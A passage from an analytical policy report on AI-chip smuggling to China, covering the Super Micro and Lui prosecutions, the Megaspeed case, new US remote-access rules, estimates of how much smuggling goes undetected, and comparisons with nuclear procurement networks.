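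Two other men in the operation face separate charges. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, identifies them as Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who headed an IT services company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, a Chinese citizen with a technology company in New York. Each allegedly conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company. EconoTimes reports that workers at an American warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of a nonexistent brand, which would have made the products look like generic computer parts to a customs officer. By the time of the announcement, the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

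### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men associated with Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then put them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.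 The servers contained H100s, H200s and the newer B200s.

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often describe all of them as diverted. The charges are more specific about $510 million worth, which allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May and would have required licences for much of Southeast Asia. Judging by the dates, the group may have been hurrying to ship before then.

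As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations that Liaw and Chang had the holds removed, that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and that false leases made it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

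Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026) and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro has cut ties with all three and says it was a victim of the deception. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

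On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman who is also a fugitive. They believe he financed purchases and arranged shipments to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) links some of these orders to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), when Super Micro's compliance staff blocked Megaspeed in early 2025, Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead.

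### Why a visual check failed

Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers, which would hold nearly 17,000 chips at the usual eight per server. Prosecutors allege that the team counted replicas and that the real servers were already in China. The replicas did not work, but they had the right shape and came with the manufacturer's boxes, labels and serial numbers.

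The audit could therefore establish only that objects resembling the servers were in the warehouse. Their serial numbers would have matched Super Micro's sales records because the numbers were genuine. Anyone who tried to run one of the machines would have discovered the deception, but a warehouse has neither the power nor the cooling to run thousands of servers. New equipment in boxes does not look suspicious, though the quantity might have. AI chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear, so a company that really needed 2,107 servers would have had good reason to install them. The false leases partly addressed this problem by suggesting that space was available.

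Testing a few machines would have been enough to detect the replicas. If half the servers had been replicas, an inspector who tested ten at random would have found none about once in a thousand attempts. This works only if the inspector, not the host, chooses the machines.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them moving serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspector's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it convinced the inspector. Prosecutors charged Sun only three months later, so investigators may already have known about the scheme. The department has not explained what first alerted them.

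### Zheng, Kelly and English, and the Lui case

The smallest alleged scheme involves Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*, they sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and planned to send them to China through Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors announced conspiracy charges, which do not require proof that any chips reached China.

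The newest of the five cases is much bigger. On 1 October 2026 officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Dennis names the company as Earthmade Computer and reports that its servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China. Wire payments totalled $176 million. In the Los Angeles case, EconoTimes writes, the shipping papers named Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so an officer checking the papers at the port would have found nothing wrong with them.

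The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", an unusual claim about the customer. The prosecutor it also quotes spoke only of smuggling to China. If the FBI can support its claim, the case will resemble the nuclear cases more closely than the other chip cases do.

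### Cases in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

In February 2025, before any of the five American cases became public, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers from Dell and Super Micro that probably contained Nvidia chips. The transactions were worth about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, told reporters that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip.

Singapore charged the men with fraud because they had allegedly lied to the suppliers about who would use the servers. It does not enforce other countries' export controls as such, so it had to charge them under its own law. Malaysian police had no similar charge to bring when they investigated the factory that made Libya's centrifuge parts, because they believed its managers had been deceived too.

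Shanmugam said the servers had gone on to Malaysia but that he did not know whether they had stayed there. Malaysian officials promised to look into it. Malaysia's clearest response has been the permit requirement of July 2025, which gives officials a law to apply to later shipments but does not help them trace servers that had already passed through.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing B300s, a recent Nvidia chip. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would be about 600 chips at eight per server. The case matters beyond its size because many servers are built or shipped in Taiwan, and Taiwanese officials can arrest people whom American officers cannot.

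### How much of the smuggling the cases cover

The amounts in the American cases measure different things, so adding them up gives only a rough total.

| Case | Amount | What it measures | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million | Payments from China | Alleged in the indictment |
| Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million | Chips that Hsu exported or tried to export | Admitted by Hsu and his company |
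| Super Micro | $510 million | Servers sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Conspiracy admitted by Sun and denied by Liaw |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Millions of dollars | Chips the men sought to buy | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Lui | Over $300 million | Servers smuggled to China | Alleged in the indictment |

Dennis adds the four precise figures and gets about $974 million. If a chip and its share of the server cost about $50,000, that sum would buy roughly 20,000 chips. The $50,000 price is a crude assumption, since the chips range from old A100s to B200s, but it is good enough to compare the result with estimates of all smuggling.

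The best-known estimate of how many chips are smuggled comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In 2025 CNAS used public evidence, including press reports of individual deals, to estimate that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody records the total, so any such estimate depends on a judgement about how many deals go unnoticed, and that judgement accounts for much of the range's width.

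In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. At $50,000 each, this would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year if the trade continued at that rate. Because this figure is a minimum, it is compatible with the CNAS median. Demand may have been unusually high in those months, since Chinese companies had just lost access to chips they could previously buy legally.

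Most of the goods in the American cases were shipped in 2024 and 2025. If smuggling in both years matched the CNAS median, the prosecuted cases would cover about 7 per cent of it. They would cover about 3 per cent at 300,000 chips a year, and all of it at the bottom of the range. Full coverage is hard to believe, because prosecutors would have to have found every important network, and the trade described by the Financial Times and the authorities in Singapore and Taiwan would have to overlap mostly with the American cases. The bottom of the range therefore looks too low, at least for 2025, but the cases give no reason to prefer the middle to the top.

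### What Nvidia says about the scale

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that the company's largest systems weigh nearly two tons and that customers know they must not divert them. The AI company Anthropic had repeated stories of chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters when it argued for stricter controls, and Nvidia dismissed those stories.

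The size of the servers would not have been an obstacle in the court cases, because the defendants allegedly used freight companies and commercial shipping routes, which carry heavy goods every day. Most of the servers in the charges were also much smaller than the two-ton systems Huang described. Nvidia was right that some smuggling stories are trivial, since nobody could build a data centre from chips carried in luggage, but that point barely applies to shipments worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

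Nvidia has also argued that building data centres from smuggled chips makes poor business sense because the company does not service them. This is a real disadvantage for buyers, but Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialised in repairing Nvidia's restricted chips, and that one was repairing as many as 500 a month. Some of these were probably A100s that China had bought legally before October 2022, so the repair figures can't show how many chips were smuggled, but they suggest that owners can keep restricted chips working without Nvidia's help.

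By December 2026 Huang had stopped arguing that there was no evidence of diversion. He told the Senate Banking Committee that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This fits the Super Micro case. Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, and Company-1 allegedly sent them to buyers in China.

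Critics reply that Nvidia's distance from the final buyer does not excuse it from looking for smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee alleges that some of the company's own licence applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. Nvidia is paid at the first sale, wherever the chip ends up, so it has less incentive to search for diversion than to sell. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of a crime in any of the five cases, and failing to find smuggling is different from taking part in it. But the company's early statements were not a reliable indication of how much smuggling was happening.

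### What the prosecuted cases reveal about the others

Prosecutions overrepresent smugglers with ties to the United States, because an American court needs some connection to the country, such as a defendant who lives there or a supplier with American records. In four of the five cases, at least one defendant had a business or a job in the country. In the Super Micro case, the payments also passed through banks in New York. A network that bought servers in Taiwan or Malaysia from a foreign seller, and paid in another currency, would leave American investigators much less evidence, even where American law covered the chips.

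The cases may also overrepresent careless people. One company that ordered 400 AI chips was called Realtor, which would look suspicious to anyone who checked. Sun worked in view of a camera. The defendants in the Super Micro case used encrypted messages, but investigators evidently obtained Liaw's texts, since the indictment quotes them at length. Buyers who got a real data-centre company to act for them and left fewer messages may still be operating.

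The uncaught networks may be no larger or cleverer than those that were caught. Big networks have more employees, suppliers and shipments, any of which can expose them. Khan's sales to Libya became easier to watch as they grew. Likewise, in the Super Micro case, rising purchases led the compliance team to impose the first holds. Small sellers handling a few hundred chips each could escape notice for longer, but it would take hundreds of them to reach the CNAS median.

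The cases show that certain controls can fail, but not how often. A manufacturer shipped servers to a customer its own compliance department had questioned, and Hsu's small company handled $160 million worth of chips. An increase in prosecutions would not prove that smuggling was increasing, because investigators may have started to look harder.

### Where the chip networks resemble the nuclear ones

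Judging by the case records, chip smuggling most resembles nuclear procurement in its paperwork. Janford's fake contracts served the same purpose as the end-user statements used to send Libya's centrifuge parts to Dubai, and Company-1 had the same role in Super Micro's records as a Dubai trading company had in the Malaysian factory's records. In both trades, someone repacked the goods in a third country before the last leg of the journey. Malaysia appears in both, first as a place to manufacture centrifuge parts and later as a stop for chips on the way to China.

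The Super Micro case most closely resembles the MKS case, in which the company's Shanghai staff supplied false customer names for transducers that reached Iran. The alleged insiders at Super Micro included a general manager in Taiwan and a member of the board. Both companies' compliance systems relied on employees to report honestly on customers and had little protection against employees who wanted the sale.

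Libya paid Khan's network perhaps $200 million at most for an entire enrichment plant, whereas Company-1 allegedly spent $2.5 billion in two years. A chip network needs fewer skills because it sells finished servers and does not have to set up workshops or train its customer's engineers.

The nuclear and chip trades also differ in who started the deals. Governments ordered the centrifuge parts, usually through a laboratory or state agency, and intermediaries then looked for suppliers. Janford's owners allegedly had access to chips and went looking for customers. In July 2025 Liaw texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" and urged him to get into the market early. Profit alone doesn't separate the two trades, since Karni, Cheng and the Tinners also worked for money. But most of the chip cases seem to lack a state programme that would have kept ordering whatever happened to the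 traders.

That conclusion is less certain than it was a year ago. Hsu's customers were Chinese businesses, according to his plea agreement, and commercial demand is enough to explain most of the sales. But prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026) and that his customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. A Chinese company can also buy chips for ordinary business and later rent them to a government laboratory. The charges describe the sellers in much more detail than the users, and a conviction would not necessarily reveal how the servers are being used now.

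If most sellers are motivated by profit, prosecution may deter them more than it deterred the governments that wanted centrifuges. The most serious charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, and a trader can switch to another product, which Pakistan and Iran could not do. Yet each arrest may also raise the price Chinese buyers will pay, making the trade more attractive to anyone who expects not to be caught.

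## Megaspeed and other companies that bought AI chips openly

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, bought Nvidia's chips under its own name. It advertises H100 and GB200 systems on its website, along with two data centres where customers can rent them. It became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today. American officials suspect that some of its chips went to China. But Chinese companies could also use Megaspeed's chips over the internet without moving them.

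### Who owned and ran the company

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its managing director was Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. Free Malaysia Today reports that Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, apparently counting from the name change. Megaspeed had no revenue in 2023, so Nvidia had almost no business record to judge it by.

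Swiftdata, which now owns all of Megaspeed, registered in Singapore in October 2023, the same month BIS extended its chip controls to Chinese companies abroad. According to media reports, Alice Huang stopped being managing director around that time. Two Singapore citizens are now the only officers listed for either company. Singaporean ownership would have helped keep Megaspeed outside the new rule, though the timing doesn't prove that this was the purpose.

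Alice Huang kept a role at Megaspeed after these changes. American agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she officially left that August. Singapore's government has described her as a former chief executive, chairwoman and "one of its key controllers". So although Megaspeed was open about what it bought, it disclosed much less about who ran the company.

The company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its cash-flow statement shows less than $1 million going into investment in 2024, so its own cash does not explain the growth.

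### What Megaspeed ordered, and for whom

Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times published its account as *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not equal what Megaspeed spent. Reuters could not establish which deals went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the American licences that some deals may have needed.

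Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, placed the largest orders with Aivres Systems, a California supplier. Aivres has ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States has blacklisted. Four of the orders cover about 6,500 servers with H100 or H200 chips, for a total of about $1.6 billion. A fifth, dated July 2025, is for 249 units of the newer GB300, for a total of $804 million. The price suggests that each unit was a full rack of 72 chips. If so, and if the other servers held the usual eight, the five orders come to about 70,000 chips. A similar rough estimate for the five American criminal cases gives a combined total of about 20,000.

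Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears in the records more often than any other customer. One $445 million agreement with Apex involves 2,248 computing modules. Speedmatrix ordered the same number of H200 servers from Aivres, so it probably bought them for Apex to use.

Apex may also have paid for much of the hardware. The records list two refundable deposits in March 2025, of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, under an agreement that runs until March 2028. Each comes to about $3.45 million a unit, slightly more than the $3.2 million Speedmatrix was to pay per GB300 unit, so the deposits would have covered most or all of the purchase price. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix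 had also pledged equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations.

Culper Research, an American investment firm, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper had bet that Nvidia's share price would fall, which is a reason for caution about its report, but the deposits make the allegation more plausible. Alibaba could not have bought the chips itself without a licence. If it funded them, held a claim over them and used them for three years, it had much of what an owner has, even if the chips never left Malaysia.

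Megaspeed's data-centre deals fit the idea that it meant to run the chips in the region. In May 2025 it recorded a seven-year agreement for 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, and three smaller Malaysian leases also appear in the records. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and a GB300 rack about 130, so the five orders from Aivres would need roughly 100 megawatts. But having about the right capacity does not prove that the chips were there. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used false leases to create the same impression.

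### From the first inquiry to the Entity List

The U.S. Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation on 16 November 2026, after press reports had drawn attention to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) summarises their statement. The Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, when its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. American agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

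Nvidia's decision may not have ended the supply of its chips. The $804 million order to Aivres for GB300s dates from the following month, though Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered them. If it did, Nvidia's list stopped only some of the companies that sold its products.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also added six other companies, including Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex. Supplying any of the seven with items covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials will presume they should refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but did not say that any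 diversion had occurred.

The department has not explained why seventeen months passed between the end-use check and the listing. It had little reason to wait for fear of alerting Megaspeed, because agents had already visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Investigators often do wait for that reason, as American and British agencies did with Khan's network. The department also didn't need to finish the criminal investigation first, since it listed the company for posing a risk. It may have lacked the evidence to persuade the other departments that share the decision.

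Soon after the listing, DayOne Data Centers decided to cut ties with its tenant Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* that Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts and that DayOne would end the relationship within 90 days. The people behind Pakistan's trading companies replaced a listed firm within weeks, but a company with thousands of installed servers is much harder to recreate under a new name. However, any servers in DayOne's buildings will have to be moved, and officials could lose track of them.

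### The evidence that chips went to China

Prosecutors have linked Megaspeed to the Super Micro case, but it is not a defendant there. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful" and that it complies with export controls. It also says it cooperated with American inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that an American law firm would lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance. The count could be strong evidence if the lawyers switch machines on and compare serial numbers with the sellers' records. Just counting boxes would prove little, because they could hold replicas like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. Even a good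 count would show only where the chips are now, not who has been using them.

Singapore's police investigated whether Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence of an offence. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said they were looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's own laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The outcome for Huang therefore does not settle whether chips went to China.

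The most concrete find so far is a GB300 rack in Shanghai, which a company called Shanghai Shuoyao pledged in November 2026 as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). Bloomberg found the rack's serial number in the lender's filings, according to its report in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A second company had described a GB200 server at the same data centre when it borrowed money in late 2025. Both products use Blackwell chips, which have always needed an American licence for export to China. The rack was also one of the very large systems that Nvidia's chief executive had suggested nobody could divert.

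The data centre has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed, but nothing published shows that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, whereas Megaspeed's largest known orders went to Aivres. Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). Although the filings are good evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, they only weakly support the claim that Megaspeed got them there.

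### Renting chips to customers in China

A company that rents computing power sends its programs and data to a data centre over the internet and downloads the results, including any AI model it trains there. An engineer in Hangzhou can do this with chips in Malaysia, and customs officers have nothing to inspect. Libya could not have used a centrifuge plant abroad in this way, because it would still have had to ship the enriched uranium home.

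Chinese AI companies depend on this arrangement. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, a leading one, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

Until November 2026, American rules dealt mainly with where a chip went and who received it. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* describes June 2026 guidance that repeated this requirement.

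According to the same 2026 article, data-centre operators acting in good faith and within the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

A Singaporean company could buy the same chips for Malaysia without a licence and rent them to the Chinese company. This was generally treated as lawful, although BIS had warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer would train models for weapons or military intelligence. BIS has now made claims in its new rule about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. It is therefore not yet clear whether Megaspeed's rentals to Apex were lawful.

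BIS (2026) said the rule that took effect on 19 November was meant to stop companies using remote computing to get around limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also covers owners who start serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk restrictions on future exports.

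BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of its measure of processing power. That is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, far fewer than Speedmatrix ordered. Repeating Meta's largest Llama 3.1 training run on 760 H100s would take about four years. The threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the system between buildings.

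For companies like Megaspeed, the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries may matter more. Before it, officials had no licence application to examine for most of these companies' orders. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the rental restrictions could help the department answer its critics. Those restrictions came more than four years after the first chip controls.

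The rental rule still depends on what the exporter knows. A front company can rent computing power as easily as it can buy a server, and the exporter may never deal with the data centre's customers. Renting does have one advantage for the United States over smuggling, because a provider can cut off a customer at once but nobody can recall a server that has been smuggled to Shanghai.

### Licensed buyers with empty offices

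Some Chinese companies applied through Nvidia for permission to buy H200s. The New York Times looked for two that the Commerce Department had approved and found empty offices at their addresses. Receptionists in the buildings did not recognise the companies' names. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the companies' executives also had links to firms under American sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times that neither the department nor Nvidia was checking buyers carefully enough.

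An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, since a business may work somewhere other than its registered address and would keep its chips in a data centre. But the licences require the seller to identify who will use the chips, and officials can't check on a user they can't find. The links to sanctioned parties are more worrying because they suggest a reason to hide. Two companies are too few to show how common the problem is among the buyers of the more than 879,000 chips that BIS approved.

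The closest nuclear precedent is the sale of MKS pressure transducers that reached Iran on genuine licences. An official who visited the stated addresses might have exposed the shell companies. But where orders were placed in the names of legitimate firms, the official would have found a real business, and could have discovered the lie only by asking it about the order.

In both cases the government relied heavily on a respected American manufacturer to know its customers. MKS relied on employees who were lying to it, whereas nobody has shown that anyone lied to Nvidia. MKS's false customers concealed a sale to Iran that officials would have refused. In 2026, however, officials were willing to let Chinese companies buy H200s, so a buyer would need a false identity mainly if it, or whoever it was buying for, had military ties or was on the Entity List.

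More often, front companies keep officials from seeing an application at all. BIS's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* describes how Pakistan's Advanced Engineering Research Organization, one of Business World's customers, had used front companies since 2010 to hide missile and drone programmes from American exporters. With the H200s, officials had the companies' names and addresses before they decided. If these buyers turn out to be fronts, the government will have failed to check properly the information it already held.

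### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Chinese universities on an American blacklist have also bought Nvidia chips, according to records reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). Whether a purchase broke American law depends on the type of chip, the supplier and the date, since a university may have bought its chips before the United States blacklisted it.

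Sharif University's name had made Iran's orders look innocent. A university on the Entity List has trouble buying under its own name, because an American exporter that checked the list would have to apply for a licence. If such a university was sold chips after its listing, a reseller may have ignored the list or not known about it, or an intermediary may have bought the chips first under another name. In either case, the manufacturer might have seen only an ordinary customer.

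### What sellers and officials could have known

The warning signs about Megaspeed became available to different people at different times.

| Date | Who could have known | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia | Megaspeed was new to cloud computing and had no revenue |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department | Its monitoring had picked up suspicious activity |
| From June 2024 | Anyone with access to Speedmatrix's corporate records | An Alibaba company had a claim over its equipment |
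| Early 2025 | Super Micro | Its own compliance staff had blocked Megaspeed, according to prosecutors |
| June 2025 | Nvidia and both governments | Agents were investigating, and Nvidia had stopped selling |
| October 2025 | Anyone | Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed |
| 23 November 2026 | Anyone | Sales to Megaspeed needed a licence that officials would probably refuse |

Nvidia had reason to ask from the start who was providing the money, because a company with no revenue was ordering equipment that only a very large customer could pay for. Asking might have led it to Apex by the middle of 2024. But Nvidia would not have been obliged to stop selling, since renting chips to a Chinese company was generally treated as lawful at the time.

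Other sellers and the data-centre landlords were in a harder position because, between June and October 2025, they had no public notice of an investigation that Nvidia and two governments knew about. Megaspeed's records list a proposed deal that August for another 100 megawatts in Malaysia. From October a careful supplier could have learned of the police inquiry, but the inquiry did not prohibit dealing with Megaspeed, and a supplier that refused might have lost the business to a competitor.

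No one has proved that Megaspeed sent any chips to China, or that its managers knew of any diversion by others. Nobody has explained publicly how the Blackwell rack reached Shanghai, or established who was behind the two H200 buyers. The promised census could help show whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. If every server turns out to be running in Southeast Asia, the suspicion of smuggling will be much weaker, but investigators will still have to decide whether Megaspeed was the real buyer or was holding the servers for Alibaba.

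## How pooling by software makes chips unlike centrifuge parts

Chip buyers and centrifuge buyers have used similar paperwork, but a server, unlike a centrifuge part, works without the rest of the order. Software can also make servers in separate buildings work on one task. Losing a shipment can therefore leave a centrifuge buyer unable to use much of the rest of the order, while a chip buyer loses roughly the servers in that shipment. The difference is only partial, because enriched uranium can also come from several plants, and chips work together less well when they are far apart.

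### The published comparison with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and other plants enrich it. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models of varying capability. In this analogy, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and Sastry and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that governments have more or less managed the nuclear one for decades.

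They also list several limits to the analogy. A capable model has far more uses than enriched uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material. The analogy is also inexact because chips do the processing, and the material they process is data. The most serious limit is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model without paying to train it. Bomb designs have spread too, but a design alone has often not been enough to produce a bomb.

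In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. One of his reasons is that chips have fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if developers got better at training a single model across several sites.

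Both works deal mainly with regulating production and use, so the analogy does not show what a buyer loses when officials intercept part of an order. Working that out requires looking at the procurement cases and at how the goods function.

### Fixed proportions and sums

A centrifuge needs its parts in fixed proportions. Suppose each machine takes a₁ parts of the first type, a₂ of the second and so on, and the buyer has n₁, n₂ and so on in hand. The number of complete machines is then

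machines = the smallest of n₁/a₁, n₂/a₂, n₃/a₃ …, rounded down.

Chips are working units, so their owner can add them together. If the owner has holdings of c₁, c₂ and c₃ chips at different sites, then roughly

usable computing = e × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ …),

where e is an efficiency below 1. It allows for the work lost because the sites are apart.

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 centrifuges and 10,000 chips. The efficiency of 0.8 is only illustrative.

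| What the buyer loses | Order for 10,000 centrifuges | Ten holdings of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 machines | 10,000 chips, worth 8,000 in one place |
| 90 per cent of one type of part | 1,000 machines | No equivalent |
| One tenth of everything | 9,000 machines | 9,000 chips, worth 7,200 in one place |

The second row resembles what happened in 1979, when France stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows that Pakistan had ordered. Without another source of bellows, the other parts for those machines would have been useless to Pakistan. Libya's position was worse because it had received none of the rotating parts for its 10,000 newer centrifuges, so it couldn't complete any of them.

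The third row shows a case in which interceptions hurt a centrifuge buyer no more than a chip buyer. If officials intercept a tenth of every type of part, the buyer loses a tenth of the machines, just as a chip buyer loses a tenth of the chips. The need for parts in fixed proportions matters only when the losses fall mostly on one type. This often happened, because nuclear buyers got different parts from different companies, and a single refusal could remove most of the supply of one part. A buyer of servers gets the main components already assembled.

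The effect of a seizure is therefore harder to predict in the nuclear trade. Seizing a buyer's only rotors can stop the whole plant, but seizing casings from a buyer who has no rotors changes nothing until the rotors arrive. Officials who don't know which part is scarcest cannot tell how much good they have done. Each seizure of chips removes about as much computing as those chips can supply, so officials can measure its effect more easily, but they cannot expect it to disable the buyer's other chips.

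The centrifuge formula also holds only at a given moment, because a buyer can reorder the missing part, keep spares or learn to make it, as Iran did with most of its components. Khan's later surplus orders would have protected Pakistan against the loss of any one shipment.

### Enriched uranium adds up too

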